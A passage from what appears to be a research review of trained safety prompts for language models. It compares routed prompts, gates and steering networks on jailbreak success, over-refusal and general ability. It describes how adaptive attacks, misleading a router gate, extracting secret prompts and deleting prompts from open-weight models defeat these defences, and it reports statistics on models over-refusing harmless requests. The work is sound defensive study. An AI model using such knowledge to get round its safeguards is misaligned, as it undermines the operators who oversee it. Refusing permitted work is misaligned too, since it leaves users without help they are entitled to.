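The experiments also included no jailbreaks, so the near-perfect refusal rates apply only to plainly worded requests. A persuasive or disguised request might not trigger the right module even when the operator has switched it on. Having several modules could also give an attacker more to exploit, since in the ablation one module can suppress another when they are badly matched.

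Finally, MOSAIC relies on the operator to choose the modules, which requires knowing which rules apply to each user. Operators can do this when the rules depend on a user's age or country, but not when they depend on what the user asks, which is why other researchers have trained routers to choose the modules automatically.

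## Experiments on prompts selected for each request

A service can use a small classifier, or router, to choose prompts for each request. HiRoute, which Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, does this with soft prompts. If the router finds a request very likely to be safe, the frozen model answers without any safety prompt. Otherwise the software adds two prompts. The first is a shared prompt, which is the same for every risky request and is meant to keep the answer safe. The second is mixed from four category prompts in proportions that depend on the request. It is meant to make the answer more useful, for example by getting the model to explain a risk or suggest a lawful alternative.

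### How HiRoute builds a prompt

HiRoute first runs the request through the frozen model and collects the last layer's hidden state for each token. The router passes these states through one transformer layer of its own and averages the results into a single vector. Two classifiers take this vector as input. The first estimates the probability that the request is safe, and if it is above 0.95, the request goes through unchanged. The second gives a separate score between 0 and 1 to each of four categories: cybercrime, economic crime, privacy violations and violence. A request can score high in more than one category.

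The weight of each category prompt is its score divided by the total:

αₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄)

Suppose a request for help with emptying someone's bank account scores 0.9 for economic crime, 0.6 for cybercrime, 0.45 for privacy violations and 0.05 for violence. The scores add up to 2, so the weights are 0.45, 0.30, 0.225 and 0.025. Each category prompt is a table of five vectors. HiRoute multiplies each table by its category's weight and adds the four tables, which gives five mixed vectors. These go after the user's text, followed by the 15 vectors of the shared prompt.

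The weights always add up to 1, however low the scores are. Scores of 0.09, 0.06, 0.045 and 0.005 would produce the same mixture as in the example. A harmful request that fits none of the four categories therefore still gets a full-strength mixture of prompts meant for other topics. The shared prompt gives such requests some protection because it doesn't depend on the category scores.

### Training the router and the prompts

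Training has two stages, and the model's weights stay fixed in both. In the first stage, the gate learns from WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labelled as harmful or harmless. The category classifier learns from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with labels for types of harm. Chen and colleagues trained the gate alone for four passes over the data and then both classifiers for another four. They didn't train the gate on the category data, so that it wouldn't treat the four categories as the only kinds of harm.

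The second stage freezes the router and trains the prompts with DPO. Each training example consists of a request, a preferred answer that is safe and helpful, and a rejected answer that is unsafe or poor. Let Δ_P be the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one with the prompts in place, and Δ₀ the same difference without them. The loss is

Loss = − log σ(0.1 (Δ_P − Δ₀)).

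The loss is 0.69 if the prompts make no difference, 0.31 if they widen the gap by 10, and 0.13 if they widen it by 20.

The shared prompt is trained on 1,200 examples without category labels, and the category prompts are trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the four categories. Both kinds of prompt are present at every step, but only one kind is updated at a time, so each learns to work with the other. By default, the shared prompt is updated twice for each update to the category prompts. When Arif and colleagues averaged two modules that had not been trained together, the result gave no protection against toxicity.

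### One shared prompt compared with four category prompts

Chen and colleagues designed HiRoute around a comparison of its two parts. They used GPT-5.4 to label each answer as safe or unsafe, then rate the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 10. A bare refusal gets 1 or 2, and an answer with concrete, feasible alternatives gets 7 or 8. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B.

| Configuration | Safety rate | Helpfulness of safe answers |
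|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.2% | 7.3 |
| Shared prompt alone | 91.5% | 5.3 |
| Category prompts alone, equal weights | 65.2% | 7.1 |
| Category prompts alone, weights from the router | 71.0% | 7.4 |
| Full HiRoute | 93.2% | 7.4 |

The shared prompt was weak on usefulness, not on safety. When asked for instructions for a cyberattack, the model with only the shared prompt apologised, said such actions were illegal and offered to help with something else. With the full system, it gave advice on protecting against phishing, malware and password theft. The category prompts produced more useful answers, but far more requests received unsafe ones. With unsafe answers counted as zero, average usefulness was 4.8 for the shared prompt, 5.3 for the routed category prompts and 6.9 for the full system.

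Zephyr-7B, another open chat model, showed the same pattern. It scored 93.0% for safety and 6.1 for helpfulness with the shared prompt, and 72.5% and 7.2 with the routed category prompts. The full system's small safety advantage over the shared prompt is less certain, because the figures come from different experiments. Without a defense, Zephyr was safe 62.7% of the time in this comparison but 40.2% in the main results, so the test requests may have differed. A second experiment with the routed category prompts on Mistral gave 69.8% safety instead of 71.0%.

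Chen and colleagues conclude that a global prompt tends to produce similar, conservative refusals for different risks, but their own results suggest that this isn't true of every global prompt. With equal weights, the four category prompts always average to the same five vectors, so they act as a single fixed prompt, yet the safe answers scored 7.1 for helpfulness. RPO and DRO also use one fixed prompt for every request. In the main results on Mistral, each scored 7.0 for helpfulness, with a safety rate of about 91%. HiRoute's advantage in helpfulness over those two methods is 0.4 points, not 2.1.

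The training data may explain much of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. The shared prompt and the category prompts were trained on different sets of preferred answers, and no shared prompt trained on the category examples was tested. The helpfulness scoring also favours less safe configurations, because only safe answers are rated, so a configuration that fails on the hardest requests is rated only on the easier ones. Undefended Mistral scored 7.3 under this rule, so the category prompts may mostly preserve helpfulness the model already had.

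Research on adapters also suggests that the training answers matter. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained separate LoRA adapters on harmful answers in different categories, then used 800 safe and informative answers to train a router that picks two adapters at each layer for each token. With four adapters, Mistral-7B's safety rate rose from 17.4% to 86.5%, and its safe answers scored 7.6 out of 10 for informativeness. When they trained the adapters on a fixed refusal instead, and the router on the same 800 answers, the model refused nearly everything and scored about 5.0. The router had seen safe answers in only four categories, but the safety rate is an average over all the categories in the dataset. This is encouraging for HiRoute, which also has to handle kinds of harm outside its four categories. However, operators using this method must store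 adapters trained to give harmful answers.

Useful refusals may not require category prompts. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) adds two vectors to the model's hidden states while it writes. The first pushes towards refusal and fades as the answer goes on, while the second pushes towards explanations and safe alternatives and grows stronger. The second vector is the same for every harmful topic. Kwon, Lim and colleagues report more constructive answers on Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5. An operator could try the same idea by training a global soft prompt on refusals that include explanations.

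### Over-refusal and general ability

Chen and colleagues also tested ACD, RPO and DRO on the same models and benchmarks. The table shows the results on Mistral-7B. The safety rate is an average over StrongREJECT, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and the over-refusal rate comes from XSTest.

| Method | Safety rate | Over-refusal | GSM8K accuracy | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
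| None | 53.2% | 1.2% | 51.0% | 5.91 | 79.3% |
| ACD | 83.6% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 3.80 | 63.5% |
| RPO | 91.5% | 40.5% | 46.5% | 5.74 | 79.5% |
| DRO | 90.7% | 18.0% | 42.5% | 6.20 | 74.8% |
| HiRoute | 93.2% | 2.5% | 48.0% | 5.86 | 78.0% |

HiRoute was only slightly safer than the other methods but had much less over-refusal. Results were similar on the other two models, Vicuna-7B and Zephyr. Over-refusal on Vicuna-7B was 3.0% with HiRoute and between 8.0% and 23.3% with the other methods. On Zephyr, it was 7.0% with HiRoute and between 14.5% and 36.5% with the others. HiRoute also reduced general ability only modestly, although Zephyr's MT-Bench score fell from 6.04 to 5.41.

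RPO and DRO cause much more over-refusal here than their original papers suggested. Zhou and colleagues describe RPO's effect on harmless prompts as minor, and DRO's over-refusal rate in its original paper averaged 2.0% on questions much like those used in training. ACD's over-refusal also looks substantial, though earlier tests left it uncertain. ACD also lowered Mistral's MT-Bench score by more than two points.

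The gate may account for much of HiRoute's advantage. Whenever it lets a request through, the user gets the undefended model's answer, and undefended Mistral refused only 1.2% of the XSTest requests. None of the competing methods had a gate, though an operator could put one in front of any of them. If a gate let through 90% of the harmless requests and RPO's suffix caused refusals in 40.5% of the rest, over-refusal would be 0.9 × 1.2% + 0.1 × 40.5%, or about 5%. The real figure would probably be higher, because the requests a gate flags are also the ones RPO is most likely to refuse. Testing RPO and DRO behind HiRoute's gate, and HiRoute without it, would show how much the routed prompts contribute.

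*PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the missing comparison, but for image generation. The system uses soft prompts trained against four kinds of unsafe image, and a trained gate that predicts how toxic a request is on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies the safety prompts by this score, so a harmless request still gets a very weak defence. Unsafe images fell from 38.2% of the output to 2.4%, compared with 6.2% for a soft prompt of fixed strength. Without the gate, more images were unsafe, and the CLIP score, a standard measure of how well images match their requests, was 22.6 instead of 26.3.

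### How reliable the gate is

A gate also adds a way for the defence to fail, because a harmful request that it misclassifies as harmless gets no safety prompt. On held-out test data, HiRoute's routers detected 85.5% of harmful inputs with Mistral, 89.5% with Vicuna-7B and 80.3% with Zephyr. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that they also flagged about 7%, 20% and 11% of harmless inputs, respectively. All these figures are consistent with a test set of only 76 harmful inputs and about 100 harmless ones, which would give each detection rate a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points.

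Those scores appear to use the ordinary cut-off of 0.5, whereas HiRoute requires a safe probability above 0.95 before it lets a request through. The stricter threshold catches more harmful requests but also more harmless ones:

| Gate threshold | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench safety rate | 82.0% | 88.5% | 90.0% | 93.5% | 95.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 50.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 48.5% | 48.0% |

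This experiment changes the threshold and keeps the prompts fixed. Raising the threshold cut unsafe answers from 18% to 5%, so most of the failures at 0.50 must have come from requests that the gate had let through. Questions that pass the gate get the undefended model's answer, so apart from chance, the drop in mathematics scores comes from questions that the gate flagged as risky.

The false alarms also suggest that the gate isn't the only reason for HiRoute's low over-refusal. The routers flag at least 7% to 20% of harmless inputs, and XSTest requests are designed to look suspicious, so some of them probably reach the safety prompts. Yet the three models declined only 2.5% to 7.0% of the XSTest requests, so they seem to answer many harmless requests even with the safety prompts in place. This inference is indirect because it combines results from two different datasets. Measuring how many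 XSTest requests the gate flagged would settle it.

HiRoute's gate was trained on WildGuardMix, so its detection rates may be lower on requests written in another style. Kwon and colleagues compared other gates on datasets that were not used to build them. CAST flagged many ordinary mathematics problems as risky, and Latent Guard missed many harmful requests. Their own gate was more consistent. It measures how closely the hidden states align with a refusal direction, averaged over all layers, and intervenes if the result is positive. HiRoute's gate uses only the last layer, so it may be more affected by that layer's quirks, although it is a trained classifier, while CAST and Latent Guard use simpler rules.

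Deliberate attacks are even harder to handle. Jing and colleagues found that altering text embeddings to mislead PromptSafe's gate cut the gate's accuracy on harmful requests from 99% to 70% and raised the rate of unsafe images from 6.3% to 11.0%. HiRoute's tests include transferred attacks, which lowered its average safety rate to 88.3%, but no attack on the router.

The category classifier is less accurate than the gate. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false labels, was 68% on Mistral, 77% on Zephyr and 80% on Vicuna-7B. Its mistakes matter less than the gate's, because the shared prompt applies whatever weights the category prompts get. When the category prompts were used alone, weighting them equally instead of using the router's weights lowered safety by only about five points.

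### Prompt length, training order and tuning

The other ablations used Mistral-7B and show how much HiRoute depends on its settings. Chen and colleagues first varied the number of vectors in each kind of prompt, keeping the total at 20.

| Shared vectors / category vectors | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 11 / 9 | 85.5% | 7.5 |
| 13 / 7 | 89.3% | 7.5 |
| 15 / 5 | 93.2% | 7.4 |
| 17 / 3 | 93.1% | 7.0 |
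| 19 / 1 | 93.7% | 6.7 |

Lengthening the shared prompt made answers safer up to 15 vectors. Beyond that, safety hardly changed and helpfulness fell. Updating the shared prompt more often had a similar effect. The safety rate was 75.0% with one update to the shared prompt for every three to the category prompts, 87.7% with equal numbers of updates, and 93.2% with two shared updates for every category update. At three to one, safety rose only to 93.9%, while helpfulness dropped from 7.4 to 6.3.

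The total length had a less regular effect. Safety rose from 78.1% with 5 vectors to 83.4% with 10 and 93.2% with 20, then fell to 83.2% with 30 and 81.6% with 40. Chen and colleagues suggest that longer prompts are harder to train on so few preference examples. Alfarra and colleagues, who had 10,000 training requests, found that more vectors gave more protection, which fits that explanation. But all the HiRoute experiments used the same random seed, so part of the ten-point drop between 20 and 30 vectors could be due to chance.

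Training order mattered as much as length. In one variant, the researchers trained the category prompts first, froze them, and then trained the shared prompt beside them. The safety rate was 74.8%, compared with 93.2% for alternating updates and 91.5% for the shared prompt alone, so badly matched category prompts can undo much of a good shared prompt's protection. MOSAIC's control tokens also needed joint training.

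This sensitivity matters because HiRoute's settings seem to have been picked on the same tests later used to compare it with other methods. The ablations on length, split and update ratio report the same three safety benchmarks as the main comparison, and the chosen setting has identical scores in both. Chen and colleagues say the threshold experiment used separate validation data, but its results at a threshold of 0.95 match the final test results exactly on both benchmarks. However, the same settings also worked on models not used in the ablations. HiRoute led the next-best method by 1.3 points on Vicuna-7B and 2.9 on Zephyr, and on the larger Vicuna-13B it raised safety from 92.2% to 97.7% with over-refusal of 2.0%.

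Leads of one to three points are too small to rank the methods by safety. The researchers checked only 20 of GPT-5.4's judgements by hand and report overall agreement. Even if all 20 had agreed, the judge's error rate could be as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level. Its mistakes may affect every method about equally, but they could also favour a particular style of refusal. The differences in over-refusal are much larger, so they are easier to trust.

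The comparison also leaves out the simplest alternative, a handwritten safety prompt. The prompt that Jiang and colleagues recommend made an earlier version of Mistral decline every unsafe request in their test set. That result makes a handwritten prompt worth testing, though it doesn't show that one would match HiRoute.

### Whether HiRoute is still parameter-efficient

HiRoute's shared prompt has 15 vectors, and its four category prompts have 20 in total. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, so HiRoute trains 143,360 parameters, about 0.002% of the number in a seven-billion-parameter model.

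The router is much larger. Its published description gives one transformer layer with eight attention heads, apparently as wide as the model's hidden states. Attention in a layer of that width needs four 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, or 67 million parameters. The description doesn't give the size of the layer's feed-forward network. With the default setting in PyTorch's *TransformerEncoderLayer*, a standard implementation, this network would add 2 × 4,096 × 2,048, or 17 million parameters, for an estimated total of about 84 million. If the network is four times as wide as the hidden states, another common choice, the estimated total is about 200 million.

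On the lower estimate, the router takes up about 170 megabytes, nearly 600 times as much as the prompts, which take up a few hundred kilobytes. It is also about twice as large as the LoRA adapters in Arif and colleagues' toxicity test and in the MOSAIC comparison. HiRoute as a whole is 1% to 3% of the model's size, which still counts as parameter-efficient by the usual standards, and the researchers trained it on two consumer graphics cards. But the tests did not include a LoRA adapter of similar size, which is the natural comparison for a method this large. An operator would also need to train a new router for each model, because the router depends on that model's hidden states.

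The method should take less computation to run than the router's size suggests. The router processes the request once and does not run while the model writes its answer. Because the safety prompts come after the user's text, the software can reuse what the model has already computed for that text and process only the 20 extra vectors. If the prompt came before the request, the model would have to process the whole request again.

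### Dynamic deep prompt optimisation

A much smaller network can also adapt the defence to each request. Dynamic deep prompt optimisation (DDPO), by Obidov and colleagues, computes one new vector for every request and inserts it partway through the model. It uses no categories or separate gate.

The method first looks for the layer that best separates harmful from harmless requests. For each layer, it takes the hidden state at the last token of every request in a small dataset, then averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. It chooses the layer with the lowest average. In the five models tested, the chosen layer was between 62% and 81% of the way through the model.

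At that layer, a network with 512 hidden units turns the last token's state into a vector of the same size. The software places this vector after the user's text, and the remaining layers process it along with everything else. Training changes only this network, rewarding a fixed refusal on harmful requests and a helpful answer on harmless ones. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the network has about 4.2 million parameters, roughly a twentieth of the lower estimate for HiRoute's router.

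Obidov and colleagues trained the network with 50 examples of GCG and handwritten jailbreaks. They then tested plain harmful requests and eight kinds of jailbreak, with 230 new examples of each. The table gives average attack success rates. The "best global prompt" is whichever of PAT, RPO and DRO worked best on that model. The "fixed vector" is a version of DDPO that inserts the same trained vector for every request. The last column shows the share of 500 harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

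| Model | No defence | Best global prompt | Fixed vector | DDPO | Harmless requests answered, no defence → DDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.8% | 1.6% (DRO) | 12.3% | 0.8% | 94.5% → 97.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 59.5% | 40.1% (DRO) | 22.9% | 0.4% | 91.5% → 94.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 35.4% | 3.0% (RPO) | 47.2% | 0.7% | 90.9% → 95.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.6% | 3.5% (RPO) | 9.5% | 1.4% | 69.4% → 93.2% |
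| OpenChat 3.5 | 71.2% | 62.9% (DRO) | 79.3% | 1.0% | 96.5% → 95.6% |

DDPO kept the average attack success rate below 1.5% on every model. The highest rate for any single attack was 4.35%, on OpenChat against PAIR, which DDPO was not trained on. DDPO also corrected much of Llama 2's existing over-refusal, which HiRoute's gate could not do because it only passes a request on to the undefended model. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most two points.

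The comparison with the fixed vector is the most direct evidence that adapting to the request helps, since both versions used the same training data and the same layer. On Vicuna and OpenChat, the fixed vector made the models more vulnerable than they were with no defence. But the fixed vector has about 4,000 trained parameters and the network about 4 million, so some of the difference in results may come from capacity. Giving the network 5 or 10 vectors to insert instead of one did not consistently help. The published tests don't include a longer fixed prompt at the same layer.

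The results for the global prompts call for more caution. In these tests, RPO cut Vicuna's MMLU accuracy from 54.7% to 26.0%, about the level of random guessing, and left it answering only 11.8% of the harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues found that RPO barely changed MMLU scores on the models they tested, which included Vicuna. On OpenChat, DRO let through 24% of plain harmful requests, but it stopped nearly all of them in Zheng and colleagues' tests, which included the same model family. The new tests used different benchmarks and may have used different training settings, but failures this large suggest that some of the global prompts could have been trained better.

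DDPO and HiRoute haven't been compared directly, and they aim for different kinds of answer. DDPO trains the model to give one fixed refusal, and its tests don't rate how useful the refusals are. An operator who only wants to block harmful requests could do that with a far smaller network. HiRoute's extra components are worthwhile only if people benefit from the explanations and alternatives. Both methods depend on hidden states that an attacker can influence by changing how a request is worded. Obidov and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's weights, but report no attack optimised against the trained network.

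## Independent tests and attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of the results so far come from the people who designed the defence, and most of the attacks they tested were not designed to defeat it. Training prepares a safety prompt for requests like those in its training data, but an attacker can keep trying different requests until one falls outside that range. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so they can do better than repeated guessing.

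Defences that change a model's weights face the same problem. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) found that attacks run directly against such models generally succeeded more often than a fixed set of prompts. Many published results still come from easier tests. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), even JailbreakBench's own evaluations of defences use attacks transferred from the undefended model.

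### Whether a defence can rely on secrecy

Mo and colleagues, who developed PAT, argue that defenders should concentrate on attackers who can't see the key parts of the defence, because an operator adds the prefix out of the user's sight and can also monitor requests and answers. They consider robustness against attackers who know everything about the defence ideal but unnecessary.

In Mo and colleagues' own adaptive test, average attack success rose to 25% on Vicuna-7B and 12% on Llama-2-7B. The prefix still stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but the attacks may have been weaker than they could have been, since the settings for two of the four allowed only five rounds of improvement.

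In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) apply the computer security standard that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows its design and has plenty of computing power. They don't regard a defence as secure if someone can break it by running a cluster of GPUs for a day. The standard goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military ciphers.

A trained prompt is only weakly comparable to a cipher's key, the one secret Kerckhoffs allowed. Someone who guesses a key wrongly learns almost nothing, but someone attacking a chat model can read each answer and adjust the next request. Nasr and colleagues measured how much secrecy helped one defence against prompt injection, which relied on a hidden test prompt. Attacks succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew about the defence and 76% of the time when the attacker did not.

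A text prompt may also be hard to keep secret. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three commercial models with an attacker that adapted to their responses, and all three revealed every secret the researchers had given them. The only defence that held was a filter in the application's code, which checked answers before users saw them. RPO's suffix is also text, and models sometimes mentioned it without being asked in Zhou and colleagues' tests. A soft prompt has no wording for a model to repeat, so it should be harder to extract through conversation, although the file containing it could still leak.

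The two sides disagree more about what a defence has to achieve than about facts. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors they have broken can still block unsophisticated attacks. A secret prompt could do the same, but a test that assumes the prompt stays secret can only support claims about attackers who don't know it.

### RPO and PAT in other researchers' tests

The broadest independent test of a trained safety prompt comes from *SoK*, a review of 272 studies by Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026). They tested nine defences on 100 harmful requests, half of which models often answered and half of which models usually refused. RPO was the only trained prompt among the defences, and they tested it against 20 attacks on five open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each attack ran against the model with its defence in place, but the researchers didn't redesign the attacks for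 each defence.

With RPO, the average attack success rate rose from 37.9% to 41.2%. The direction of this change depended on the judge:

| Judge | Change in attack success with RPO | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads only the answer | +3.2 points | +2.1 to +4.3 |
| HarmBench classifier | −0.8 points | −2.3 to +0.7 |
| Check for refusal phrases | −2.0 points | −3.5 to −0.7 |

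RPO looks best when the judge only checks for refusal phrases, as expected, since its training rewards refusal text. Hong and colleagues prefer the first judge because it checks whether the answer contains harmful material. They also show that the HarmBench classifier can be unreliable when an attack rewrites the request. For one attack, they ran the classifier on the same saved answers with either the original request or the rewritten one, and the share labelled harmful differed by 71 to 87 percentage points.

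The suffix had large effects in both directions, which mostly cancelled out in the average. In 17.7% of cases, the model gave a safe answer without the suffix and a harmful one with it. Since the overall rate rose by only 3.2 points, the suffix must have prevented a harmful answer in about 14.5% of cases. RPO reduced the success of two attacks by 36.2 points each but increased that of four others by 14.6 to 25.5 points. One of those four, GCG, had been part of RPO's training.

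The problem was similar for plain harmful requests, where 19.5% of answers changed from safe to harmful with RPO. Some of these changes may come from the test setup, because GradSafe had a rate of 6.6% on the same measure even though it only screens requests, which shouldn't make an answer harmful. But RPO's rate is about three times as high, so its suffix probably caused many of the changes. Alfarra and colleagues found that random vectors can weaken refusals, and a nonsensical suffix may do so too when it doesn't suit the model.

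RPO modestly reduced performance on ordinary tasks, lowering accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 1.8 points and the share of instructions followed on IFEval by 7.2 points. PrimeGuard, which routes each request according to its risk, lowered these scores more, by 4.0 and 9.9 points, but cut attack success on the same models to 6.9%. This mildly supports treating requests differently according to risk, though the two methods differ in too many ways to credit routing alone. Hong and colleagues also limit their conclusions to the settings they tested, so a different RPO suffix might have done better.

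Researchers developing competing methods have tested these prompts too. They have an interest in showing that their own method is better, so their results deserve less weight. Obidov and colleagues, who developed DDPO, measured these average attack success rates over nine types of test, including plain harmful requests:

| Model | No defence | PAT | RPO | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.8% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
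| DeepSeek 7B | 59.5% | 62.1% | 58.0% | 40.1% |
| Vicuna 13B | 35.4% | 21.3% | 3.0% | 16.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.6% | 8.7% | 3.5% | 6.1% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 71.2% | 69.3% | 71.4% | 62.9% |

PAT and RPO barely helped on DeepSeek and OpenChat, the two models that most needed protection. Mo and colleagues got much better results for RPO on Vicuna-7B, which they report in a version of the PAT paper that uses RPO as a baseline. RPO reduced average attack success from 70.8% to 9.2%, but it also lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.55 to 4.98. PAT reduced average attack success to 1.8%.

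That version also tests PAT on jailbreaks that people had shared online, with less favourable results. With the prefix, the success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 61% to 36% for jailbreaks from the first half of 2023 and from 67% to 25% for those from the second half. On GPT-4, the rates fell from 43% to 19% and from 42% to 17%. Many of the attacks still worked even though they were static and their writers knew nothing about PAT.

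### How examples affect a written safety prompt

An operator can also weaken a safety prompt by accident. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, published in February 2026, tested whether adding example conversations changes the protection that two handwritten safety prompts provide. One prompt gave the model the role of a safe and helpful assistant, and the other described its task as giving safe and helpful answers. The researchers then added three examples of either ordinary questions and answers or refusals of harmful requests.

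They applied six fixed jailbreaks to requests from AdvBench and used a guard model as the judge. The table gives the safety rate with each prompt alone and the change in percentage points after adding examples.

| Model | Role prompt | With ordinary examples | With refusals | Task prompt | With ordinary examples | With refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 94.9% | +4.3 | +3.9 | 96.0% | −1.9 | −3.4 |
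| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | +1.0 | −1.9 | 93.1% | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 95.5% | −0.4 | +2.2 | 92.7% | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 94.6% | +0.6 | +4.5 | 96.5% | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 90.8% | −5.0 | −13.2 | 77.4% | −4.9 | −15.9 |

The researchers conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. The evidence is stronger for task prompts, which lost an average of 6.6 points with ordinary examples and 8.7 with refusals across all five models. The reported gains for role prompts were 2.0 and 2.2 points, but these exclude the reasoning model. With it included, the figures in the table average +0.1 and −0.9. Across the study's four datasets, the average effect on role prompts was slightly negative, at −0.6 and −0.9 points, and varied widely.

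The paper attributes the difference between the two kinds of prompt to examples drawing attention away from a task instruction but reinforcing a role. The first claim fits the attention formula, in which any added text reduces a prompt's share of attention. But this also happens to role prompts, so the first claim can't explain the difference without the second, which the experiments don't test separately.

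The study included no trained prompts, but a soft prompt also shares the model's attention with other text, so an operator who adds examples should repeat the safety tests with them in place. The results for Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode are another reason to retest. Without a safety prompt, the reasoning mode's safety rate under attack was 52.0%, compared with 75.6% in the ordinary mode, and adding examples made the reasoning mode less safe with both prompts.

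### HiRoute under transferred attacks

Chen and colleagues tested HiRoute, their routed method, against GCG. They optimised attack strings against each undefended model, then reused them on the same model with HiRoute in place.

| Model | Safety rate under attack, undefended | Safety rate under attack, HiRoute |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 29.5% | 87.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 54.7% | 89.3% |
| Zephyr-7B | 19.7% | 88.0% |
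| Average | 34.6% | 88.3% |

This improvement is large and consistent across models that started from very different levels. But HiRoute averaged 95.2% safe answers over the same three models in the main tests, so if the requests were comparable, the attack raised the share of unsafe answers from 4.8% to 11.7%.

Chen and colleagues warn that they didn't aim any attack at the router or the trained prompts, and that their results don't show robustness to every form of GCG. The router matters most because any request it classifies as safe goes to the undefended model. Suppose the undefended model is safe 34.6% of the time under attack, and the prompts raise this to 95% for the requests they reach. If 10% of attacks get past the router, the overall safety rate is 0.1 × 34.6% + 0.9 × 95%, or about 89%. If half get past, it falls to about 65%, even though the prompts work as well as before. The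 published test doesn't measure how many would get past if the attacker tried to mislead the router.

### What adaptive attacks on RPO imply for other prompts

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that attacks adapted to RPO succeeded 96% to 98% of the time on HarmBench. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests on that benchmark, attacks had succeeded an average of 3.2% to 29.6% of the time with the suffix, depending on the model.

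The new figures show that a determined attacker can defeat RPO, but they don't measure how much work the suffix adds for the attacker. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker a large budget to test whether each defence could be broken at all, and they caution against using their results to rank defences. RPO could still be worthwhile against people who try a few published jailbreaks, though Hong and colleagues' results cast doubt on that.

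Other kinds of defence share this weakness. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Circuit Breakers, which changes a model's weights to resist jailbreaks, failed every time on HarmBench. An operator therefore can't assume that replacing a prompt with fine-tuning will solve the problem.

The study didn't include soft prompts trained against jailbreaks. Such prompts can express more than RPO's 20 tokens, and an attacker who works only with text can't write an input that matches their vectors. But the attacker only needs to find a request that the model answers despite the defence. The closest tested case is DefensiveTokens, soft prompts that stopped nearly all fixed prompt injections but only about half of the optimised ones. Wolf and colleagues' theorem also suggests that making a behaviour rare won't rule it out, provided that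 the theorem's assumptions hold for the prompted model.

Routed prompts may be harder to attack in one respect, because the defence changes with the request, but they also give the attacker a second target, the gate. The best available guide to how well a gate might resist attack is Nasr and colleagues' tests of four prompt-injection detectors. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. HiRoute's gate may do better or worse than these detectors, because it uses the model's hidden states, while at least three of them are separate text classifiers. Jing and colleagues have shown that an attack can mislead a similar gate for image generation.

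Nasr and colleagues think that training against attacks can produce real robustness only if the attacks are optimised during training. RPO and PAT already do this to some extent, but RPO picks from a few known methods and PAT updates a single string. More recent work on prompt injection suggests that a stronger version can help when the model's weights are trained. *SecPO* (2026) used adversarial training on Llama-3.1-8B, and in its adaptive tests two attacks each succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 89.1% and 84.6% against an earlier weight-based defence. Whether a soft prompt could achieve anything similar is an open question. In the DefensiveTokens comparison, full fine-tuning resisted optimised injections better than the trained vectors did, so a soft prompt may have too little capacity to match it.

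### Removing the prompt from an open-weight model

Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the safety prompt, so they don't need to attack it. HiRoute uses the same frozen model without the safety prompts as its reference during training. Leaving out the prompts and the router lowers Mistral-7B's safety rate from 93.2% to its original 53.2%. Removing the defence takes no training and doesn't damage the model, and it works equally well whether the defence is a hard prompt, a set of prompt modules or DDPO's small network.

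A person with the weights can also remove safety fine-tuning, either by retraining the model on harmful answers or, as Arditi and colleagues showed, by erasing a refusal direction. Both methods take more skill than deleting a prompt file. A developer who publishes a model's weights therefore can't rely on a prompt to control what other people do with them.

Public weights also help people attack a hosted copy of the same model. They can download the undefended version, develop attacks on it in private and then try them on the service. PAT's main GCG and AutoDAN tests and HiRoute's GCG test represent this situation, in which the attacker has the model but not the prompt. The attacker can also see which attempts fail on the service and adapt to the prompt without having a copy of it.
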